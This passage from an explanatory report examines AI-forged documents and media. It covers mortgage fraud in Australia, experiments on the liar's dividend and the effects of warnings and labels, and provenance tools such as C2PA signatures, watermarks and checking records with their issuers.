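Some vendors have an interest in reassuring customers, since a firm that sells checks on pictures of documents would not want them to think such checks are hopeless. Entrust argues in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025) that ChatGPT and similar tools will change how firms build fraud detection without bringing a "fraud apocalypse". The claim fits the low shares that Sumsub and LexisNexis report, but Entrust made it in June 2025, before generators could reliably produce a whole page of small print.

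All these figures mainly concern identity papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* reports that ID cards made up 72% of the forged identity documents in Sumsub's data, passports 13% and driver's licenses 10%. The figures are a poor guide to forgery of payslips, bank statements and receipts, which have fewer security features and which nobody seems to count as systematically.

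### Home loans in Australia

Australian investigators have looked closely at false loan documents, but their records so far contain little evidence of AI use. In February 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest home lender, had found about A$1 billion in suspect home loans. According to a March briefing for ministers, released as the Australian Treasury's *FOI 4410* (2026), the only known signs of AI in the case came from media commentary. Lenders had told officials informally that the false documents they were seeing were still largely made by "traditional" methods. But the Treasury thought AI had strong potential to help people make them.

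AUSTRAC, the agency that monitors financial crime, then compared data from ten banks. Its August statement, *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*, reports potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect loans, with inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs and business activity that was invented or impossible to verify. The statement does not mention AI, though AUSTRAC's staff were presumably looking for it, since the agency had named AI-enabled identity fraud as a growing threat in May (Chmiel, 2026, *AUSTRAC Names AI and Crypto as New Laundering Layers*).

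The same brokers, accountants and law firms kept appearing across the suspect applications. A dishonest accountant can sign a genuine letter that states a false income, and will confirm it if the lender phones to check. AI is of little use in this kind of fraud because nobody needs to forge the letter.

Richard Atkinson, who heads fraud and identity in Australia and New Zealand for the credit-checking company Experian, gave a very different account the day after AUSTRAC's announcement. He said that finding AI-made payslips and bank statements by manual review was "nearing on impossible", and that the jump in their quality correlated closely with the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro the previous November (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*). Experian sells fraud checks, and Atkinson gave no count. But his account and the Treasury's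 can both be right, because Commonwealth Bank had approved its suspect loans by February, and probably approved most of them before Nano Banana Pro was released.

The most quoted figure came in October from an online survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers by the research platform OurTop10, in which 18% said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan application. Bank statements were the most common, 9% mentioned employment documents, and 6% mentioned payslips or other proof of income. Despite its headline, Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) says that the survey did not separate people who prepared truthful documents from people who falsified them. The 18% would include someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter about her job as well as someone who used one to double her stated salary.

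The 18% is therefore an unreliable estimate of fraud and could be too high or too low. Some of those who said yes did nothing dishonest, and some who had committed fraud would not admit it to a pollster. The share who said yes was 56% among respondents under 30 and 36% among those aged 30 to 45, so the overall figure could be 18% only if at least half of the sample was over 45. Many of those older borrowers presumably took out their loans before these tools existed, so AI use, honest or not, is probably higher than 18% among people applying now.

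## How people judge evidence once they know it can be faked

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which looks after Britain's railway lines, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). Its staff did not need to believe the picture to have good reason to do this. If running trains over a broken bridge would do a thousand times as much harm as a needless inspection, even a 0.1% chance that the bridge is broken justifies stopping the trains.

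People who know that evidence can be faked may still believe a fake, or act on it in case it is real. They may also doubt genuine evidence, or stop judging the evidence itself and rely on whoever presents it. A warning that protects people from fakes may also make them doubt real evidence, so a useful experiment has to measure how much people believe both fake and real evidence.

### Fakes do harm even when viewers suspect them

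*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation. Crudely edited videos did as much damage as AI-generated ones, while text-only fakes did little. Fact checks reduced the harm. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study in which fakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected they were fake, and fact checks did not fully repair the damage.

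*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that deepfakes were about as credible as false stories in text or audio. But a vivid clip may leave a bad impression whether or not the viewer believes it, in which case credibility ratings would understate the harm.

### The liar's dividend

In 2018, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that genuine recordings become easier to deny once people know convincing fakes exist, an effect they called the liar's dividend.

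*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend as one minus the probability a viewer should assign to a genuine recording being real. For the photograph of the warehouse fire, the dividend is 1% when the forgery rate is 0.1% and 28% when the forgery rate is 5%.

A bare denial should add little doubt, because guilty people deny things too. If innocent people always call such evidence fake and guilty people do so four times in five, a denial should cut a credence of 72% only to 68%. It does more if it persuades the listener that forgery is more common than they thought. If a denial makes the forgery rate seem ten times as high, credence falls from 99% to 93% for a listener who had put the rate at 0.001, and from 72% to 27% for one who had put it at 0.05. A denial is therefore much more effective once fakes are fairly common.

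### Politicians who call a true scandal fake

The main test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about the remark, but in two of the experiments some watched a video of it.

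In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others read an invented reply that called the story fake. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support compared with no reply, in standard deviations.

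| How participants learned of the scandal | Reply stressing uncertainty | Reply blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text (four experiments combined) | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

When the evidence was text, a single false denial substantially reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, about 44% of readers who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the false denials. Opposition fell somewhat even among supporters of the other party.

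The usual summary is that false denials work against text but not video, and three of the four video tests support it. In the fourth, which was part of the later experiment, the denial worked. Only 8% of participants in that experiment had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021, so growing awareness may have made the denial more plausible. But the experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and used a different recruitment company. The wording may also have favored the denials of text, because those politicians only had to say that a story was untrue, while the ones on video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake.

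It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend comes from new technology. In a separate text experiment with 2,996 people, calling the story misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be chance. Liars may have had most of this benefit long before AI, although Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now.

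Three experiments found no clear change in belief. The last experiment asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% of people who saw no reply believed so, compared with about 36% of those who saw a denial. If we treat these percentages as degrees of belief, the denial cut the odds that the politician said the words by about 28%. That would be reasonable if guilty politicians call stories fake about 70% as often as innocent ones do.

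### A newer test with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that participants in earlier research had kept trusting video because many already knew the clips. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two little-known American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants imagined seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk, then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

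The deepfake claim raised ratings of leadership ability from 2.97 to 4.39 on a 7-point scale for one politician and from 3.01 to 4.07 for the other. It also made people more likely to think the video was manipulated. For the first politician, that rating rose from 4.09 to 5.21, where 4 meant undecided.

This experiment did not include a politician who stayed silent. An apology confirms the drunkenness, so the gap may reflect the harm done by an honest answer more than the benefit of lying. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. More worryingly, the average viewer of the first politician's clip was unsure whether it was real, even after reading that he had apologized for it.

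The liar's dividend for video is probably larger in 2026 than it was in 2021, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Schiff and colleagues expected denials to work less well against video because people thought it was harder to fake than text. That belief is now much less accurate, and as people learn this, the benefit of denying a video should move closer to that of denying a written report. Recordings would then be less effective as the backstop Rini describes.

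### Denials outside the laboratory

Schiff and colleagues list several real cases of politicians suggesting that evidence was fake. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, answered images of police violence in Catalonia by mentioning "fake photos that date back to 2012". Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days". All three men relied on a general belief that forgery was common, and didn't need good AI fakes to exist.

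Doubt can also hurt the person in the recording. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. During the Iran war, people wrongly identified a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI-generated, according to Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend*. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that he had posted a "proof of life" video amid such doubts.

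All these denials concerned photographs, sound, video or written reports. People also mistake real evidence for fake without a politician's prompting. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* found that viewers often took authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician shown belonged to their own party.

In court, a claim that evidence was faked may have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the other side must spend time and money answering it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* gives the example of a commander who answers a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio.

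### What warnings do to genuine news

Journalists and schools often warn people about AI fakes. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how AI tools could produce a false article and photograph of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another group watched AI tools make a poem and picture of a car built from potatoes, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, half of them genuine, had happened.

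The video about disinformation raised the odds that a participant would call an item fake by 16%, or about four percentage points. The effect was about the same for genuine and false items, and the video did not make people better at telling them apart. The video about art had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. People who had not already known about generative AI were more suspicious throughout, so the doubt did not come only from knowing what the tools can do.

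*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked participants which way they leaned when they couldn't decide whether an image was real. About 70% of those who had judged everyday scenes said "AI-generated", as did 89% of those who had judged more unusual ones. Yet the second group accepted about 60% of the AI images as real and rejected only about 21% of the real ones. Their suspicion applied to images they were unsure about, and good fakes didn't make them unsure.

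More specific advice can help people spot fakes without making them as suspicious of real images. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier training by Chen and colleagues that raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips about particular flaws improved detection without raising doubt about real images. It suggests that Chen's participants grew suspicious because their training included no real faces.

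### Training intelligence analysts

In 2024 Kamali and colleagues tested a 30-minute class on 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images before the class and 40 after it. The instructor showed 50 AI-generated images and pointed out signs such as waxy skin, impossible objects and inconsistent shadows. The instructor also showed 7 real images with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, so that analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI. Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the class and the other set after it, and the rest judged the sets in the opposite order.

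The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%. It attributes most of this to real images, where accuracy rose 14 points from 67%, and concludes that analysts were rejecting fewer genuine pictures.

The paper's own estimates suggest a smaller gain, mostly on AI-generated images. The 9 points are how much more one group's score changed than the other's. But both groups took the class, so this difference mainly reflects how much easier one set of pictures was. The published estimates allow a fairer comparison between scores on the same pictures with and without training.

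| Images | Set A, untrained | Set A, trained | Set B, untrained | Set B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| Real | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| AI-generated | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% |

On this reading, the class raised accuracy by five or six points overall, about eight on AI-generated images and about three on real ones, though rounding could shift each figure by a point or two. Other results in the paper fit the lower estimate. The paper divided the analysts into three groups of about equal size by experience in digital forensics, and their gains of 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points average 5.5. A separate analysis found a slight shift towards calling images AI-generated, though that could be chance.

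The class still helped. An analyst's verdict of "real" multiplied the odds that an image was real by about 2.8 before training and about 4.6 afterwards. The class also seems to have avoided the rise in false alarms that Chen's training caused. But trained analysts still rejected about a third of the real images, much as untrained lay people did in the SLED-1400 test. The AI images came from older versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and newer generators leave fewer of the flaws that the class taught analysts to spot.

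### Labels on AI images

Labels are warnings about particular items, so they should reduce trust in other items less than general warnings do. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 Germans twelve Instagram-style posts, half of which contained AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labels on the AI images lowered belief that the events had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabeled posts by about a fifth as much.

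Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, but made participants more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Participants also doubted true claims when the accompanying image had an AI label. They were treating information about how an image was made as evidence of whether the claim was true.

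Treating a missing AI label as a sign that a video is real is risky because platforms miss many fakes. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms labeled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard markers of AI origin. In the audit's sample, 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified had a label. Even if platforms never wrongly label real videos as AI-generated, a missing label multiplies the odds that a video is real by only about 1.5.

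### Relying on the source

When people can't judge an item by its appearance, they can ask who is vouching for it. In a 2024 essay quoted by Mind Matters, Harris, who writes on the philosophy of misinformation, compares video to testimony because the strength of each as evidence depends on who presents it.

The best evidence that people behave this way comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz. About half had to spot AI-generated pictures among real ones and got only 28% of the answers right. The others had to say where real pictures had been taken and got 88% right.

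The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets and platforms by about 0.05. Trust in the newspaper, which started near the top of the scale, fell by less than 1%, while trust in X, already very low, fell by about 12%. Yet readers who took the AI version visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the others in the three days after the quiz. Five months later, they were about a third less likely to have canceled their subscriptions.

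Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every outlet less reliable but harms careful ones least. Readers then trust the newspaper slightly less but need it more. The model fits the results, but most participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and its heaviest readers made the extra visits. People without a trusted outlet may respond to the same quiz by giving up on the news, but the experiment included too few non-subscribers to tell.

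A shift towards known sources also hurts honest strangers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most genuine recordings carry a digital signature, a missing signature becomes a reason for doubt. Suppose that four in five people with a genuine photograph of the warehouse fire sign it, and forgers can't sign theirs. At a forgery rate of 0.05, the editor's credence after receiving an unsigned photograph drops from 72% to 38%. The editor would be less likely to believe a bystander whose old phone can't sign photographs, and anyone in the bystander's picture could deny it more easily.

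### How far doubt spreads

No long-running survey appears to measure how much people trust photographs, video or documents. The closest data on change over time come from the voice game that researchers ran in 2021 and again in 2026, when players were worse at recognizing real voices. Schiff and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the media. Among those who read about a scandal and saw no denial, 28% said yes in February 2021 and 23% in November 2022. Both samples came from the same recruitment company. Many things could have caused the drop, and the question was more about journalists than about evidence.

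Some experiments suggest that doubt spreads. In one, a quiz about pictures lowered trust in whole news organizations. *The Effectiveness of Warnings on Multimodal Disinformation* (Lussier-Daigneault, 2025) tested a general warning on 533 people. The warning reduced the credibility of false climate claims about as much in video and audio as in text, but the study included no genuine items. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes users of Sora, an app for AI-generated video, who came to suspect that the comments and profiles around the videos were also fake.

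Other results show limits to these effects. In experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that false denials did not change trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no change compared with an apology. In February 2026, nearly a year after the German newspaper's quiz, Campante and colleagues surveyed 1,683 people and found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. Labeling some images made people trust the unlabeled ones slightly more.

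Doubt therefore seems to spread easily among items in the same feed, such as pictures, clips, headlines and comments, but the effects are small and may fade. Repetition could change these effects, since most of these studies gave people only one warning or denial, and someone who follows a war online may see dozens in a week.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a warning about AI pictures makes people doubt a phone company's call log, a bank's own statement or a satellite image bought from the satellite's operator. Image generators have made scans of documents and screenshots of satellite images easier to fake, but not records that come directly from the company that holds them. People who judge a kind of evidence by its reputation are likely to miss this difference. They may doubt a bank's own records as much as a screenshot, or trust a screenshot as much as the records.

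## Ways to check evidence that do not depend on how it looks

A bank can confirm a customer's balance from its own account records, without looking at his screenshot. Other checks also rely on something that is hard for a forger to reach. A device or office can sign a record when creating it, and a company that runs an AI generator can hide a mark in the output. A reader can also ask the issuer directly, or look for a second source that the forger doesn't control.

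### Signing at capture or issue

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. To sign a file, software computes its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a matching signature without the private key.

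A forger can create a pair of keys too, so a checker who has a public key also has to know whose it is. An organization that checkers already trust issues a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular company, device or office. Web browsers have used such certificates for decades.

In an electronic passport, the issuing country digitally signs the name, portrait and other data on the chip. A border officer's reader checks the signature against that country's public key, and the officer compares the portrait with the traveler. Someone could copy the data and signature onto another chip, so many passports also hold a private key that never leaves the chip. The reader sends a random number for the chip to sign, which a copy can't do without the key. Passing both signature checks shows that the country issued this chip with these data, though the applicant may have lied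 or an official may have taken a bribe.

Universities and licensing offices can sign digital certificates in a similar way. LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation group, describes a system in which an issuer signs a credential, the holder presents it, and a verifier checks it. The verifier also needs to know that the issuer is entitled to grant it, so a governing body publishes a registry of approved issuers.

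The main standard for photographs, video and sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google and Sony. Under this standard, a signed record called a Content Credential is attached to a file. The record contains statements about the file, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties them to it (C2PA, 2025). An editing program can add a new credential that refers to the old one, building a history. If somebody edits the file with a program that ignores the standard, the history has a gap, and the reader has to rely on whoever signed last. According to C2PA, a credential shows that the statements are intact and come from a signer on the C2PA trust list, but not whether they are true.

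### One photograph, from the shutter to the newsroom

Suppose a bystander photographs the warehouse fire with a Pixel 10, which attaches a credential to every JPEG from Google's camera app. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that the phone's security chip creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The phone then sends Google's certificate service evidence that the private key is inside a genuine chip, that the phone started up with an approved version of Android, and that the request came from the real camera app. The service issues a certificate without requiring the owner's identity.

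When the bystander takes the picture, the app records how it was made, computes the hash and signs both. The certificate will expire, so the phone adds a signed time to show that the certificate was valid at that moment. The time comes from a clock that the owner can't adjust and that keeps running without a connection as long as the phone stays on.

The editor receives the original file by email and opens it in a checking tool. The tool recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the public key, and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. It can also check whether the issuer had revoked the certificate by the time of signing. According to the documentation on docs.rs, the result is "invalid", "valid" or "trusted". The editor needs "trusted", because a forger who invented a certificate could still get "valid". If someone had added a flame to the picture after signing, the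 hash would not match and the check would fail.

A "trusted" result is evidence that a genuine copy of Google's app recorded the picture at the stated time. The editor still has to confirm that the burning building is the one the picture is said to show.

At a forgery rate of 0.05, a photograph raised the editor's credence from 20% to 72%. Suppose that one honest photographer in five has a phone that signs its photographs, and that one fake in 50 carries a trusted signature. A signed photograph raises her credence to 96%, and an unsigned one still raises it to 68%.

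### How signatures fail

The most common failure is that the credential is lost before the picture reaches the viewer. Social media platforms often resize or compress pictures, and many discard the credential when they do. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online store and hide an identifier for it in the picture as a watermark. If there is no watermark, software can search the store with a fingerprint, a code that near-identical pictures share. C2PA recommends that a person review any fingerprint match, since such matches are only approximate.

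A forger can also get a trusted signature on a false picture. Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (August 2026) presented an AI-generated image that C2PA's checks accepted as an unedited Pixel photograph. It also presented a video that YouTube wrongly labeled as captured with a camera. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* describes a failure after which Nikon suspended signing for its Z6 III camera in September 2025.

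Such failures can make a signature count against a photograph. Suppose 40% of fakes carried a trusted signature, while only 20% of honest photographers had a phone that signs. At the same overall forgery rate, a signed photograph would raise the editor's credence to 58% and an unsigned one to 78%. Signatures help only if they are much easier for honest people to get than for forgers.

Phones and cameras are harder to protect than passports because they have to sign whatever their owner photographs, and the owner may be the forger. A passport carries data that a government signed earlier, and its owner has no way to get new data signed.

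Apple has moved signing into the camera sensor itself. Its Reference Image is an optional mode on the two iPhone 18 Pro models, which Apple announced in September 2026, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the sensor creates its own key in the factory and signs the raw pixels before they leave it. The phone stores the result as a "digital negative". If the owner chooses, Apple's servers check the negative, convert it into a viewable picture with minimal processing, and sign that picture with Apple's own signature. Apple also runs an AI model on the raw data to check whether it has the physical characteristics of that type of sensor. If a camera's pictures drift too far from those characteristics, Apple can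 revoke everything that camera has signed.

None of this stops someone from pointing a real camera at a fake picture on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection online. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its analysis looks for photographed screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that the subject was three-dimensional, but only in still images, and a forger could still stage a scene with real objects.

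Adoption has grown quickly among manufacturers. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members and calls 2025 a turning point, citing the Pixel 10 and a Sony video camera that signs its footage. These examples and the membership figure don't show what share of the pictures an editor receives still carry a credential.

### Marks that generators add

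A watermark identifies fake pictures instead of authenticating real ones. Google's SynthID makes changes to the pixels that people can't see but Google's detector can recognize. Because the mark is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot that removes a C2PA credential. OpenAI now adds both SynthID and credentials to its images and offers a service that checks for them, according to Wu and colleagues. In July 2026, Google's detector helped fact-checkers debunk a hoax photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital.

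Finding an AI generator's mark in a picture shows that a participating generator made or edited it. The scene may still be real, since someone may have used an AI tool only to tidy up a photograph. Not finding a mark is much weaker evidence that the picture is real. Suppose 60% of the fakes a newsroom receives carry a readable mark, and the detector wrongly finds one in 1 of 10,000 real photographs. Finding a mark multiplies the odds that the picture came from a generator by 6,000, but finding none multiplies the odds that it is real by only 2.5. If forgers switch to generators that add no mark, so that only 5% of fakes have one, the 2.5 falls to about 1.05.

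Forgers can switch to a free model they download, or they can try to remove the watermark. In August 2026, researchers presented MarkNull, a technique that strips watermarks from AI-generated images without depending on a particular model.

Even an obvious mark helps only people who notice it. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* describes a news host who believed a deepfake in August 2025 even though it carried a prominent AI label.

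Some governments now require AI-generated content to be marked. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, though companies whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add these marks. The article also requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The code of practice that the European Commission published in June is voluntary. China's rules, in effect since September 1, 2025, require both visible labels and hidden marks from the generation services and platforms they cover. In a 2026 campaign, Chinese authorities removed more than 5.6 million illegal items and penalized about 49,000 accounts, but those totals include much that was unrelated to AI.

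These laws should increase the share of AI pictures that carry a mark, but mostly for pictures made by people who were not trying to deceive anyone. A fraudster with a downloaded model can ignore them. The laws could also make people more likely to believe unmarked pictures, as labels did in experiments. Lynch and Hanna say Google wants to avoid this by sorting media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of into "AI" and "not AI".

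### Asking the issuer

A lender who doubts a bank statement can ask the bank to check it against its own records. This check does not depend on how convincing the statement looks. The lender needs the account number, the customer's consent and a way to reach the bank that did not come from the statement, since a forger can print a false phone number on it.

This check is especially informative when the answer is no. In the South Korean case of the 23-won balance, the judge could reasonably have been 83% confident that a certificate presented by an ordinary person was genuine. If banks have a record of 999 in 1,000 certificates they issue, learning that the bank had no record would have cut that confidence to about 0.5%.

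Lenders increasingly get financial records directly from the source instead of relying on the customer's copy. With open banking, the customer logs in to the bank and permits it to send transactions straight to the lender. Martin (2026), in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*, reports that two large Australian mortgage groups want brokers to use such services, along with employment checks and income data from the tax office. Blake Buchanan, who manages one of the groups, described fraudsters who pay for real payroll software to produce "legitimate" payslips. Examining such a payslip won't reveal the fraud, but the salary won't appear in the bank or tax records.

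Genuine records can still mislead. In salary staging, someone arranges real payments into an account so that they look like wages, and the bank will truthfully confirm every one. Christa Malkin warned that verified figures can still leave out part of the borrower's story. An insider, such as a dishonest accountant, can also enter a false record or confirm a false letter. The issuer's own system may also be wrong. If someone had asked the Post Office to confirm a shortfall, it would have given the same figure from its faulty Horizon system.

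### A source the forger doesn't control

When evidence has no issuer to ask, or the issuer is under suspicion, the checker needs a record from somebody else. This second record adds a great deal if one forger could not have made both, and almost nothing otherwise. The checker should therefore find it herself, because a record that arrives with the first may come from the same person. Ten websites carrying the same picture from the same account also count as one source.

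The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), describes how analysts assessed damage in Ukraine in 2022 by comparing images from Maxar, Planet and the European Sentinel satellites. It also recommends comparing images from different types of sensor, such as radar and ordinary cameras. Hospitals can similarly check a scan from an outside clinic against the patient's history and the clinic's logs.

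A match shows only that two records agree about what they both cover. Images from two satellites may confirm that a building collapsed without showing who destroyed it. Such checks also take time and access, and datos.gob.es points out that journalists, charities and ordinary citizens often can't get the alternative images.

| Record | What the checker does | What a pass shows | How it can still mislead |
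|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | Checks the government's signature | A government issued these data on this chip | False application, corrupt official, lookalike traveler |
| Signed sensor data, as in nuclear-test monitoring | Checks the sensor's signature | Nobody has changed the readings since signing | Someone disturbs the sensor or cuts its connection |
| Satellite image | Finds it in the operator's archive | The operator supplied this image for that place and date | The operator alters or withholds images |
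| Photograph | Checks the credential and the trust list | An approved device recorded this picture | Compromised device, staged scene, photographed screen |
| Bank record | Gets it from the bank with the customer's consent | The bank recorded these transactions | Staged payments, insider, error in the bank's system |

Archives and bank records have an advantage over signed photographs, because the person who wants the checker to believe the claim never handles them.

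### Privacy, exclusion and power

If a phone signed every photograph with the same key, anyone could link a picture its owner posted anonymously to one posted under a real name. Google therefore uses each key for only one photograph. But this means someone who exposes one forged Pixel picture can't use its key to find others from the same phone. Gregory praises Apple for not collecting location data and for preventing such links by putting the same Apple signature on every developed Reference Image.

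The World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that C2PA lets people remove some sensitive details and intends credentials to be optional, but that a company's product could override these protections. C2PA's own study of possible harms lists loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. A government could, for example, require journalists to sign their footage with their names.

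People without signed records lose out as others acquire them, a risk the forum's full report also notes. netwars' *Facts are scarified* argues that signing suits broadcasters, who control how their work reaches the public, but is unworkable for citizens filming news as it happens. Cost is another barrier, since Apple's feature needs one of its most expensive phones. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony opened its proof of capture to individual photographers under a paid license.

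Checking a document with its issuer also excludes some people. A refugee can hardly ask the government she fled to confirm her birth certificate. Someone paid in cash has no salary record for a bank to share, even if she is honest about her income.

Issuers and the companies that certify them gain power. A device maker that wants "trusted" results for its cameras has to sign a legal agreement with C2PA and meet its requirements. Apple alone decides which Reference Images to certify, and it keeps the workings of its fraud model secret. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible because publishing the details would help attackers. But a photographer whose pictures Apple revoked by mistake would have trouble proving the mistake.

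### Wilde's case for institutions

Gavin Wilde, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the emphasis on technology is misplaced. In *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), he accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to recognize, but argues for better institutional backstops instead of digital ones. The podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025) draws on centuries of fakery and the 2024 elections to consider a response centered less on technology. Habgood-Coote similarly criticizes "technochauvinism", the assumption that a technical solution is always best.

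Events since then mostly support Wilde in cases where an issuer exists, such as the South Korean one. Digital checks also rely on institutions, because someone must decide which signers belong on a trust list and revoke the keys of cameras that fail. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, a certificate is useless if the public distrusts the certifier.

That last point also limits Wilde's case, since the institutions people would have to rely on are, according to the article, themselves eroding. Some have also given people good reason to distrust them. The Post Office insisted on records that were wrong, and satellite operators withheld images at the request of a government involved in the war. Signatures help here because an issuer can't quietly change an item once it has been signed and copied. Poynter, a journalism institute, describes early projects that use tamper-evident records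 for evidence of war crimes, and historians who have secured the testimonies of 60,000 genocide survivors.

Institutions can confirm only what they have on file, and they usually have no copy of a bystander's video. A digital signature from the bystander's phone can help in that case, and so can ordinary reporting. An editor can call the bystander, ask for pictures taken just before and after the video, and find someone else who was on the street.

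## Which institutions are most exposed

An institution is more exposed when it relies on photographs, recordings or copies of documents, which used to be hard to fake, and does not routinely confirm the facts with whoever holds the original record, such as a bank or a satellite operator. Exposure also grows when forgers have more to gain, which raises the forgery rate f, and when short deadlines leave staff no time for checks they know how to make. It falls when an opponent stands to lose from the decision, because the opponent has a reason to look for flaws and often knows things the decision-maker does not, such as that the man in the video was abroad that week.

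Some of these protections can make up for the lack of others. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 items an office receives are fakes that look real. If staff check half the items at the source, 10 fakes get past them, and if opponents expose half of those, 5 remain. With neither protection, the office accepts all 20. Courts are a good place to see the difference, because only some proceedings have opponents.

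### How a recording reaches a jury

In a US federal court, Rule 901 requires a party offering a recording to present only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. The jury then decides whether it is. Lawyers call this the Rule 104(b) standard. On some other questions, such as whether an expert's methods are reliable, judges apply the stricter Rule 104(a) standard and must themselves find the point more likely true than not.

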